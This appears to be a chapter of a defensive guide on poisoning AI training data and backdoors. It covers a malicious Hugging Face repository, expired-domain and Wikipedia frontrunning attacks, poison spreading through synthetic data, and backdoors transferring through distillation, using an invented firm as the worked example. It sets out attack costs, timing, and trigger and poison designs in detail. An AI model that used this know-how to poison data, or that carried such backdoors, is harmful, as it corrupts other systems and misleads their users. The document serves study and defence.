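In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds and removes personal details in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A firm like the one in the example might well want to use it to remove customers' names from captured conversations. By 7 May, a copy from an unrelated account, Open-OSS, had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the copy, describes the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction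 to run a script after downloading. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns of automatically generated names. Nobody knows how many real people ran the script. Because download and like counts can be inflated, they are poor evidence that a file on a hub is genuine.

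The harm came from the script, so scanning only the weights would have found nothing. A look-alike dataset could also contain poisoned records but no malicious code, in which case a malware scanner wouldn't help. The firm's best protection is to follow the link from the publisher's own website instead of searching the hub, and to check the account name letter by letter.

### Content that changes after publication

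Some image datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute as files, so their publishers release a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can change the images after the list is published. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers call this *split-view poisoning*, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address.

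At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend $60 a year on expired domains and control at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains hosting its images had expired by then.

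Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. They never served any images, but they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

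Wikipedia is vulnerable for a different reason. Developers train on complete copies of the encyclopedia, which its operators made on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit stays in the copy for good if it is there when the copying software reaches the page. The software worked through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most of them to within about 30 minutes. They call an edit timed to this moment *frontrunning*. For a set of articles $D$, the share that an attacker could poison is

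$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} (1 - p_i)\,b_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that editors remove the edit to article $i$ before the software copies it, and $b_i$ is 1 if the attacker made the edit in time and 0 if not. Editing earlier makes $b_i$ more likely to be 1 but also raises $p_i$. With the best timing, the share was 6.5% for English. Among the other languages tested it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large scale, but an attacker with one subject in mind needs only a few articles.

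Six of the image datasets now publish a hash for every image, and the most popular download tool can check them. But three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes. The check also discards a lot of good data, because websites often resize or recompress their images. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash.

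For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. They estimated that editors take 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism. About $1 - 2.5/24$, or 90%, of articles would therefore be safe from an edit made at a random moment, provided that the attacker doesn't keep restoring it. Another option is to hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. The researchers told Wikipedia about the problem, but in May 2025 *AI Data Security*, a guide from the US National Security Agency and its partners, still described the copies as happening at known times.

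The invented firm's hub file contains the text itself, so expired domains matter only if the firm fetches pages that the records link to. A more likely problem is that the publisher, or someone who breaks into the publisher's account, replaces the file.

### Hashes, signatures and pinned versions

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from the whole of a file. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and the function's designers intended that nobody could feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The publisher computes $h = H(x)$ for the original file $x$ and publishes $h$. The firm receives a file $x'$, computes its hash, and accepts the file only if

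$$H(x') = h.$$

If the publisher posts the hash next to the file, an intruder who takes over the account can replace both. A *digital signature* makes this harder. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that secret key and that the file hasn't changed since. An intruder who replaces the file can't produce a valid signature for it without stealing the secret key. The firm has to get the public key from somewhere the intruder doesn't control, such as the publisher's own website, or the intruder could replace the key too.

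*Pinning* means asking for one exact version instead of the latest. Hugging Face stores each saved change to a repository as a *commit* with its own identifier. If the firm's download code specifies that identifier, later changes to the repository don't affect what the firm receives. The publisher might delete the old version, so the firm should also keep its own copy.

Few developers seem to do any of this. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in code that used flagged models, and none of the patterns included a hash or signature check. Hugging Face advises users to pin a commit but doesn't require it. Its library for loading datasets skips the hash check by default to save time.

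None of these measures shows that a file is harmless. If the publisher adds 250 poisoned records before computing the hash, the hash will match, the signature will be valid, and everyone who pins that version will get the poisoned records. Hugging Face likewise says that signed commits guarantee where a file came from, but not that it is safe.

Users can't verify a publisher's account of how a model was trained by retraining it and comparing the hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that training can't be repeated exactly, so even an honest repeat produces a file with a different hash.

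### Poison that was there from the start

A dataset's publisher can write poisoned records or unknowingly accept them from a contributor. The firm can check who the publisher is, read a sample of the records and screen the rest. It can also compare the file with independent sources. The NSA guide suggests this for data from the open web, where a developer might keep an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This could also help check factual claims in support answers, but it would discard correct answers that appear only once.

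Models are harder to inspect, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading the weights. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a US intelligence programme that spent several years trying to detect backdoors in finished models. They conclude that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and models it relies on. Statistical tests on the weights worked much better on small models than on large ones.

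Add-on weights are small and easy to share, but they work properly only with the base model their author used. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no software tool tracks this dependence. If the firm pins the add-on but always downloads the latest base model, it can run a combination nobody has tested. The firm needs to pin both and test them together.

Files that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied two small files that often accompany a model: a script that prepares prompts and tidies up answers, and a settings file that the script reads. They built a pair in which the script altered the model's answers only when the matching settings file was present. The attack worked with fifteen models without changing their weights. Someone who inspected either file alone had little reason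 to suspect it.

This is not strictly data poisoning, because nothing changes in training. But if the firm ran its teacher with such a pair of files, the altered answers would enter the synthetic data even though the teacher's weights were clean. The firm can reduce the risk by using its own script and settings with downloaded weights. If it has to use the publisher's, it should test the whole bundle and compare the final answers with the model's raw output.

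Training data can combine in a similar way, as the *Homeopathic Learning* experiments showed with poisoned and clean records.

### Official guidance and paid suppliers

The NSA guide is the most detailed official advice on the subject. US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies wrote it, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced it on 22 May. The guide is mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but much of it would suit a small firm.

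The guide recommends checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and digitally signing it on arrival. It recommends signature methods that should withstand quantum computers. The data should then go into a database that only allows additions, where every edit creates a new signed entry and the old one remains. The software should check the database's certificate before each training run and abort if the check fails.

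Some of the guide's advice on poisoning is outdated. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that extra clean data makes little difference for simple backdoors. The guide also suggests that sudden changes in a model's performance point to an attack and slow ones to ordinary changes in the data, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change.

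The guide says that data buyers should strongly consider asking suppliers for a formal certificate that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier can sign this honestly and still deliver poisoned data unknowingly, so the certificate is probably more useful for settling who pays if the data turns out to be poisoned. The guide also suggests that suppliers describe how they filter their data and provide test results, which would help the buyer judge the data better than a certificate would.

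Buying data, unlike downloading it, also lets the firm set conditions. The firm could ask for a code for each person who wrote records, and then apply the same limit per contributor that it uses for its own customers. It could also insist on fixed files with hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that a supplier who provides a continuous feed may change its cleaning methods without telling anyone, which also changes the customer's dataset. But paying for data does not by itself protect the firm, because an attacker can take a job writing records for the supplier.

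### Taking in the 10,000 records

The invented firm might handle its hub dataset as follows. (All the details are invented.)

1. An engineer finds the dataset through a link on the publisher's website, notes the identifier of the current commit, and downloads that version to an isolated computer that holds no passwords or customer data.
2. The download contains a text file and a loading script. The engineer deletes the script and reads the text with the firm's own code.
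3. The file's hash matches the published one, and the signature is valid.
4. The engineer downloads the previous release, from eight months earlier, and computes a separate hash for every record in both. In the new file, 9,700 records match the old release and 300 don't.
5. Staff read all 300, which takes five hours at a minute each. Forty are spelling corrections. The other 260 are new answers that recommend the same repair company, and all of them came from one contributor.

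The 260 answers may be an honest contribution from someone who likes that company. But they outnumber the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in pretraining, and the publisher can't identify the contributor. The firm leaves out all 300 changed records and uses the other 9,700. The hash and the signature didn't help it decide, because the publisher had signed the new answers too.

The 9,700 remaining records are unchanged since the earlier release, but they could have been poisoned even then. Staff therefore read a random sample of 200. If 250 of the 9,700 are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

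$$\left(1 - \frac{200}{9{,}700}\right)^{250} \approx 0.5\%.$$

If only 50 are poisoned, the chance rises to 35%. To lower it to 5%, staff would have to read about 560 records, which would take more than nine hours. Even then, they may not recognise a poisoned record, particularly if its answer is correct.

Finally, the engineer stores the 9,700 records and adds the publisher, the commit identifier and the hashes to their origin records. When training starts, perhaps months later, the software recomputes the hashes and stops if any differ. This check protects against tampering by the firm's own employees or anyone who has broken into its storage, since the hub can't change the stored copy.

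## Generating synthetic data with a model that may be poisoned

The invented firm gets its 15,000 synthetic answers from one larger model. If someone has poisoned that model, any of the answers could be poisoned too, but whether they are depends largely on what the firm asks the model.

### From prompt to training record

The firm collects prompts and sends them to the generating model. It may attach a *seed document*, an existing text (such as a help page) that the model rewrites or turns into questions and answers. A filter then removes poor replies, and the firm stores the rest.

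| Step | What the firm does | How an outsider could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Collects or generates support questions | By asking questions as a customer, or by publishing a prompt list on a hub |
| Seed documents | Gives the model help pages or forum posts to work from | By writing a forum post or a comment on a page |
| Generating model | Runs a downloaded model or pays for access to one | By poisoning its training data or altering its weights |
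| Filter | Drops weak answers, often using another model's scores | By testing poison against the same public filter beforehand |

*Agentic Large Language Models* warns that an attacker who compromises any stage of such a pipeline can poison the data, and that synthetic datasets are usually too large to check in full. The firm's staff would need 250 hours to read all 15,000 answers at a minute each.

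### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (September 2025), Liang, Ye and colleagues measured how often a poisoned model puts the attacker's content into the data it generates. They fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. They gave it clean prompts from other parts of the same datasets and counted the answers that contained the attacker's content.

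Three of the attacks had no trigger and planted a slant against a politician, a false value for the mathematical constant *e*, and a recommendation of one technology company. The other three were backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests, reply negatively or refuse to help. Most of the poisoned models behaved as the attacker intended when a prompt mentioned the subject or contained the trigger.

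The synthetic data was still nearly clean. Liang and colleagues put the infection rate below 0.1%, but in their detailed results only 12 of 21 ordinary attacks stayed below that. Eight fell between 0.12% and 0.45%, and one version of the false constant reached 1.10%. All of these rates are below the 2% in the model's own training data.

Their explanation is that ordinary prompts rarely touch the poisoned subject. They examined about 4.3 million prompts from three public datasets. In Tulu 3, a general chat dataset, 0.09% of prompts concerned one poisoned subject and 0.24% another. The figures were 0.23% for a safety dataset and 0.00% for a reasoning dataset. A simple formula shows why this matters:

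$$\text{infection rate} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b.$$

Here $q$ is the share of prompts that touch the subject or contain the trigger, $a$ is how often the model inserts the content in reply to those prompts, and $b$ is how often it does so in reply to other prompts. Ordinary poison makes $a$ large but leaves $b$ close to zero, so the infection rate can't rise far above $q$. Poisoning 40% of the model's training data instead of 2% wouldn't help the attacker much, because $a$ can't exceed 1 and $q$ stays the same.

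But $b$ isn't always zero. The 1.10% result came from an attack that used the reasoning dataset, where almost no prompts were about the poisoned subject. The model probably brought up the false constant while answering other questions.

### How the prompt list changes the risk

At a rate of 0.09%, about 14 of the firm's 15,000 prompts would concern the poisoned subject. Even if the model poisons all 14 answers, the attacker gets fewer poisoned records than the 50 to 90 that planted a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But support questions cover far fewer subjects than general chat, so a much larger share of them may concern the product that a competitor wants to disparage.

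| Prompt list (invented example) | Share about the poisoned product | Poisoned answers, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.09% | 14 |
| Support questions, one product among 100 | 1% | 150 |
| Support questions, a best-selling product | 10% | 1,500 |
| General chat, with 250 prompts from the attacker's accounts | 1.8% | 263 |

The last row drops the study's assumption that the attacker can't influence the prompts. Liang and colleagues list real users' questions among the usual sources of prompts. If the firm reuses customers' questions and accepts 5 per account, 50 accounts can supply 250 questions about the chosen product. Those questions would be harmless because the poison comes from the model's replies, so a filter that checks only the prompts would find nothing.

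The firm should therefore settle the prompt list before generating anything, and record where each prompt came from. It can count and cap the prompts about each product, and look into any product with more questions than its sales would explain. Staff could also write the most sensitive answers themselves, which would take about 12 hours for 150 answers at five minutes each. Capping the prompts about each product doesn't help against an unknown trigger, though a trigger made of odd characters is unlikely to appear in the prompts by chance.

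*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a user who downloads a compromised image generator and has it make training pictures for a classifier. The user needs pictures of every category, so the prompts are certain to include the attacker's target. Some of the pictures made for that category contain the trigger, and the classifier learns the backdoor from them. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* describes an attack in which one such generator infects many classifiers without further action by the attacker. The firm would be in a similar position if it asked a model for 1,000 example messages in each support category.

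### Poison designed to appear in unrelated answers

Liang and colleagues then looked for a way to make poison spread even when the prompts are clean. In their Virus Infection Attack, the attacker places the poisoned content inside otherwise normal answers on many subjects. The model learns to produce it on almost any subject, which raises $b$ in the formula above. The next table gives the lowest and highest results among the versions they tried. Success is measured in the poisoned model itself.

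| Attack | Infection rate, ordinary poison | Infection rate, spreading poison | Success, ordinary poison | Success, spreading poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant against a politician | 0–0.2% | 1.3–85.6% | 36.6–100% | 26.8–78.0% |
| False constant | 0.2–1.1% | 0.2–62.4% | 84.2–100% | 89.5–100% |
| Recommended company | 0.02–0.06% | 0.4–87.8% | 0–5.3% | 0–94.7% |
| Backdoor: harmful requests | 0–0.1% | 22.0–66.7% | 84.9–89.9% | 85.9–92.9% |
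| Backdoor: negative replies | 0–0.5% | 53.0–65.7% | 24.5–100% | 18.5–64.0% |
| Backdoor: refusals | 0–0.4% | 26.3–64.2% | 54.0–100% | 27.5–58.3% |

In four of the 21 tests without a trigger, poison designed to spread was little or no better at it than ordinary poison, but in the other 17 the infection rate was between 14% and 88%. Two of the three backdoors usually worked less well in the poisoned model when the poison was designed to spread. In slides about the study, Liang and colleagues call this an apparent trade-off. They largely avoided it by making half of the poisoned examples ordinary and half spreading. With this mix, those two backdoors had success rates of 69.5% to 100% and infection rates of 35% to 79%.

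The attacker's ultimate target is the model trained on the synthetic data. According to the paper, poison designed to spread succeeds about as often in that second model as in the first, whereas ordinary poison loses most of its effect. The paper plots these downstream results but doesn't tabulate them, so they are harder to assess than the infection rates. It also warns that the half-and-half version may not achieve a high success rate downstream.

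The infection rates probably overstate the harm somewhat. An answer counts as infected if it contains the attacker's content, even if the answer then contradicts that content. One printed answer gives the false value of *e* but then identifies the number as π. Another is a letter to an estate agent that includes the remark about the politician.

Anyone reading such answers would notice something wrong. At an infection rate of 22%, the chance that 20 random answers are all clean is below 1%. But an attacker who wants 250 infected records among 15,000 needs a rate of only 1.7%, and at that rate the chance is about 71%.

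### Seed documents written by strangers

Poison can also enter synthetic data through the source text given to a clean model. To test this, Graf and colleagues, who also estimated how many planted web comments reach training data, planted four kinds of poison in web pages. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each page paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | Share of documents where it survived |
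|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer to a question | 70.0% |
| Trigger attached to the harmful question | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of earlier text | 1.0% |

Rewriting usually separated the harmful answer from its trigger, which would break the backdoor but leave the harmful text in the dataset. The triggers were artificial strings, and an ordinary phrase would probably survive rewriting more often. The experiment did not train a model on the rewritten text.

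Suppose the firm makes its 15,000 records from 3,000 seed documents, five from each, and some of the seeds are posts from a public support forum. If an attacker writes 50 of those posts and claims survive at the measured rate, the dataset will contain about

$$50 \times 5 \times 0.653 \approx 163$$

poisoned records. The generating model is clean in this case, so testing it would find nothing.

The firm needs to vet the seeds. It could use only its own manuals, but it would then lose the questions customers really ask. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added material. They didn't test these measures. If a seed turns out to be bad, the firm can use the parent IDs in the origin records to find and delete all five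 records made from it.

### Repeated phrases and perplexity

Spreading poison puts the same content into answers about different subjects, so the firm can search for that repetition. An engineer could group the prompts by subject, count every phrase of about six words in the answers, and list the phrases that appear in many unrelated groups. Liang and colleagues didn't try this, but it would probably have caught their slants and false claims, because they used only three wordings for each. In the firm's dataset, 250 infected answers in three wordings would contain about 83 copies of each wording. If an attacker used more wordings, the engineer would have to search for repeated claims instead of phrases.

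Harmless phrases recur too. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found "testament to" in text from several companies' models. In Czech, one Gemini model used a four-word phrase 1,921 times per million words, compared with 346 for AI-written text overall. The engineer should therefore compare each phrase's frequency with its frequency in another model's answers to the same prompts. Of the phrases that are unusually frequent by comparison, the engineer should first check those containing a product name, a link or a factual claim.

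The study tested only one check, perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict. A sentence that doesn't belong raises perplexity for a few tokens, so the detector averages it over a short moving window and flags the text if any window's average exceeds a threshold.

| Text | Flagged, 3-token window | Flagged, 7-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| Attacker's content in a random place | 87.2% | 40.8% |
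| Content in a chosen place | 45.6% | 19.6% |
| Content in a chosen place, with wording that blends it in | 29.2% | 11.6% |

The paper reports a precision of 68% for the best-disguised text in the three-token test, but that figure holds only if half the texts are poisoned. If 250 of the firm's 15,000 answers were poisoned, the detector would flag 73 of them along with about 2,006 clean ones, so its precision would be 3.5%.

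The researchers also ran the detector on examples the attacker had written, not on answers the poisoned model generated, so the results for synthetic answers could be quite different. The firm shouldn't calculate perplexity with the generating model, because a poisoned model would assign low perplexity to the attacker's content.

### Comparing independent generators

A model from another developer is unlikely to contain the same attacker's content. *CleanGen* (2024) uses this to block backdoors while a model is answering. It compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a reference model give each token. If the suspect model's probability is much higher, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice. The reference model can also be poisoned, provided the same attacker hasn't compromised both.

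The firm could do this during generation if it ran both models itself and they divided text into tokens in the same way. If it gets only text from the models, it can send both the same prompts and compare the answers. Even unpoisoned models word their answers differently, so staff should look for differences in facts, recommendations and links. If 14 of the 15,000 answers contained ordinary poison, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about one of them, so staff would do better to compare every answer about the products that a competitor is most likely to target.

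Two companies' models may be less independent than they look. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* suggests that phrases such as "testament to" spread because developers train models on other models' output. The attacker's content could spread the same way, and two models that had both picked it up would agree. Comparing the text of independent models can also miss poisoning. A bias can pass through text that never mentions it, as in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), and a backdoor can pass through token probabilities that the text doesn't show.

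### Repeated rounds of generation

The firm may later use its new assistant to write the next synthetic dataset. Liang and colleagues repeated this cycle for five generations, training each model on the previous one's answers. The ordinary poison became much less effective after the first generation, but the spreading poison remained about as effective and sometimes became more so.

The infection rates suggest why. Ordinary poison made up 2% of the training data and at most 1.10% of the output, so its share fell by at least 45% in one round. If later rounds had the same effect, which is an inference from that single round, its share would fall to at most 1.1%, then 0.6%, and eventually almost nothing. Spreading poison often went from 2% to about 60%, a thirtyfold increase that can't continue at that pace because the share can't exceed 100%.

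A habit can persist across model releases without anyone intending it, as happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", though the habit also grew in responses without it. Engineers later found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

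OpenAI thinks that reusing model outputs as training data can reinforce such a habit, but it doesn't say how much of the increase came from reuse and how much from the reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and still had the habit. The firm should therefore search for recurring phrases before each training run.

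Which model the firm trains in each round also matters. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of social bias, distinguishes between restarting from the original model each time and continuing with the latest one. If the firm continues with the latest model, old content can persist in the weights after the firm has deleted the data, whereas after a restart the content can return only through the data. Restarting takes more computing power, but it makes deleting a bad batch much more effective.

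Adding some human-written records may not be enough. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeatedly retrained image generators on their own pictures while an attacker influenced which pictures were kept, and adding a limited amount of real data didn't stop the attack. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a support assistant. The firm can still watch for the problem by comparing phrase counts from every round. If a product claim appears in 0.5% of answers in one round and 2% in the next, staff should find out why before training on those answers.

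## Distilling a model whose teacher may contain a backdoor

So far, the hypothetical firm has trained its assistant only on text from its larger model. If it downloads the larger model and runs it on its own computers, it can also train the assistant on that model's token probabilities. These give the assistant more information per token than the text alone, but they can pass on a backdoor even when all the text looks normal.

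### What text and probabilities pass on

A student that learns from text minimises the *cross-entropy*, the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. A student that learns from probabilities minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $q_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ at one position and $p_i$ is the student's, the divergence there is

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

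Engineers often minimise a weighted sum of the cross-entropy and KL terms. Cross-entropy raises the student's raw score for the token in the text and lowers the score of every other token. The KL term changes each token's score in proportion to $q_i - p_i$, so it raises the score of any token to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does.

Suppose a backdoored teacher gives "Sorry" a 2% chance of being the first word of an ordinary answer, and the student gives it 0.1%. The firm collects one answer to each of 100 questions. About two begin with "Sorry", and a filter for needless refusals removes them. (If the firm had set the teacher to always pick its most likely token, no answers would have begun with "Sorry".) Training on the text of the other 98 answers makes "Sorry" slightly less likely in the student. Training on the teacher's token probabilities for the same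 98 answers pushes the student towards 2%, even though a reviewer who reads the answers will see nothing unusual.

The effect is stronger if the engineers flatten the distributions first. A temperature of 2, for example, replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In a choice between two tokens, a probability of 2% becomes 12.5%.

### Rare triggers and common words

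How much of a backdoor shows up in a teacher's probabilities depends on the prompts. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled each of six backdoored versions of Llama 2, an open model, into a clean copy with 7 billion parameters. Each teacher answered harmful questions when its trigger was present. The students learned from the teachers' probabilities on the 52,000 prompts in the Alpaca dataset. The researchers then asked teachers and students 300 harmful questions, with and without the trigger, and used another model to judge the replies.

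Most of the backdoors failed to transfer. The strongest worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher but 2.0% in the student, and none worked more than 5.7% of the time in any student. The trigger words rarely appeared in Alpaca's instructions. Attackers choose rare words so that ordinary users don't set off the backdoor by accident, but ordinary prompts then rarely trigger it during distillation either.

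De Muri and colleagues then made a trigger from several words that are each common in the prompts but rarely occur together. Any one of the words moves the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, though too little to show in its text. In the Alpaca version, each word occurred between about 3,800 and 5,400 times, so the student trained on thousands of these small shifts and came to associate the words with the behaviour. To test this explanation, the researchers removed every prompt containing any of the words, then put the prompts back in stages. The backdoor transferred better as they restored more prompts, and most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one of the words.

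The next table gives some results for a Llama teacher with 8 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. ShareGPT is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Planted behaviour | Prompts the attacker expected | Prompts the user chose | Student with trigger | Student without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Alpaca | Alpaca | 23.9% | 1.9% |
| Harmful answers | Alpaca | ShareGPT | 7.8% | 2.2% |
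| Harmful answers | Alpaca, ShareGPT and coding | ShareGPT | 59.9% | 6.4% |
| Replies in French | Alpaca | Alpaca | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Replies in French | Alpaca | Coding | 50.2% | 1.9% |
| Replies in French | Alpaca | Maths | 10.6% | 0.2% |

The success rate of about 60% is close to the best case, and reaching it requires the attacker to know roughly which words will be common in the user's prompts. An attacker who can't name the dataset may still guess well, because general English words turn up in many datasets. But preparing for several datasets at once weakens the attack. Success on Alpaca fell from 23.9% to 16.9% when the attacker also prepared for ShareGPT and coding.

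Some of the high figures mostly reflect weakened safety training rather than a backdoor. After distillation, a student from the Qwen family gave harmful answers 63.3% of the time with the trigger and 45.3% without it. Ordinary testing would reveal this weakening. In another test, the French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, a model from a different company (68.6% with the trigger and 3.3% without), so choosing a student from another developer is not a reliable protection.

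In this attack, the attacker trains the whole teacher and publishes it, and so has more control than someone who adds a few records to its training data.

### Measuring selectivity

Comparing a student's responses with and without the trigger can still mislead, because the student might react to any odd string. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with *control strings*, which are as long as the trigger but were not used in training. The experiments covered three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), with teachers of 3 to 4 billion parameters and students of 0.5 to 1 billion. The trigger was a rare string that made the teacher refuse an ordinary request. Some teachers were trained with the trigger at a random place in the prompts, and others with it always at the end.

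Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, with a loss that weighted cross-entropy and KL divergence equally. The researchers then tested teacher and student on the same 120 instructions. They prepared eight versions of each instruction (one with the trigger, six with control strings and one unchanged) and collected eight replies to each version, for a total of 7,680 replies per model.

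They define *selectivity* as the refusal rate with the trigger, $A$, minus the average rate with the six controls, $C_1$ to $C_6$:

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j.$$

Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at random positions refused 96% of the time with the trigger and 51% of the time with a control string, so their selectivity was $0.96 - 0.51 = 0.45$. Their students refused 16% of the time with the trigger and 19% with a control, so their selectivity was $0.16 - 0.19 = -0.03$. The students had not inherited a response to that particular string, although their 16% attack success rate would look like a weakened backdoor without the control.

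Selectivity can also fall because the backdoor reacts to more inputs. Gemma students refused 79% of the time with a randomly placed trigger and 26% of the time with controls, up from 14% with controls in the teacher. Their selectivity fell by 0.32, although the backdoor had clearly transferred and now reacted to more inputs. An auditor therefore needs both refusal rates as well as the difference between them.

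### Students trained without a teacher

A distilled student might have learned its backdoor from the teacher or from the triggered prompts and their answers. To separate the two, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same 3,000 prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the planted refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. The table gives average selectivity over three runs.

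| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random place | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random place | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random place | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With the trigger at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned records alone, and the teacher added almost nothing. This agrees with the small fixed counts that Souly and colleagues found. A firm can therefore vet its teacher perfectly and still end up with the backdoor. In the invented firm's dataset, 150 records are 0.3% of the total.

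In this case, the attacker has to control the answers as well as the prompts. A clean teacher would answer a triggered prompt normally, so records with attacker-controlled answers are more likely to come from the hub file or from captured conversations in which hidden instructions altered the reply.

Qwen students rarely learned the backdoor without a teacher, and most of the teacher's effect came from its text. With the trigger at the end, students refused 95% of the time after training on both the teacher's text and its probabilities, 62% after training on the text alone, and about 10% without a teacher. The text-only and no-teacher datasets had identical triggered records, so the difference between those two rates must come from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit text from its own model family more easily than human writing, which leaves it more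 capacity for the few poisoned examples, but they haven't tested this directly.

Selectivity also depended on the number of triggered prompts in the dataset. For Qwen students, it was 0.01 with 60 triggered prompts and 0.51 with 150. With none, it stayed within 0.004 of zero in every model family, even though the teachers contained the backdoor.

Distillation can also change where in an instruction the trigger works. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger only at the end still refused 44% to 89% of the time when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused 10% to 14% of the time with the trigger in the middle and 85% to 88% with it at the end. An auditor who tested only the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

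### Comparing text with probabilities

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They distilled backdoored teachers on 3,000 ordinary questions from the public Dolly dataset, using either the teacher's text or its probabilities. The students saw no examples of the backdoor. The refusal rates below are for a trigger made of common words, modelled on that of De Muri and colleagues.

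| Student | Trained on text, with trigger | Trained on probabilities, with trigger | Trained on probabilities, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.0% | 19.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 3.0% | 69.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.0% | 56.5% | 6.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 85.5% | 4.0% |

Students trained on the teacher's text were no more likely to refuse than models not distilled from the teacher. The other study's figure for Qwen students was 62%, but its prompts included the trigger, so the planted refusal appeared in the teacher's text. Training on text therefore protects the student from a trigger only if the prompts don't contain it.

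Rare triggers gave a more worrying result. The largest Gemma student refused between 41.5% and 46.0% of the time with three rare strings that the distillation prompts were not designed to contain. Sumit and colleagues found nothing in the corresponding case, possibly because they counted a refusal only if it began with the exact planted sentence. When Mansurov and colleagues required the exact sentence, every student scored 0%, including the one that a judge model put at 85.5%, because the students worded their refusals differently. The judge agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 samples. But Mansurov and colleagues didn't use control strings, so some of the refusals with rare strings may be a reaction to any strange string. They also trained most of their models only once.

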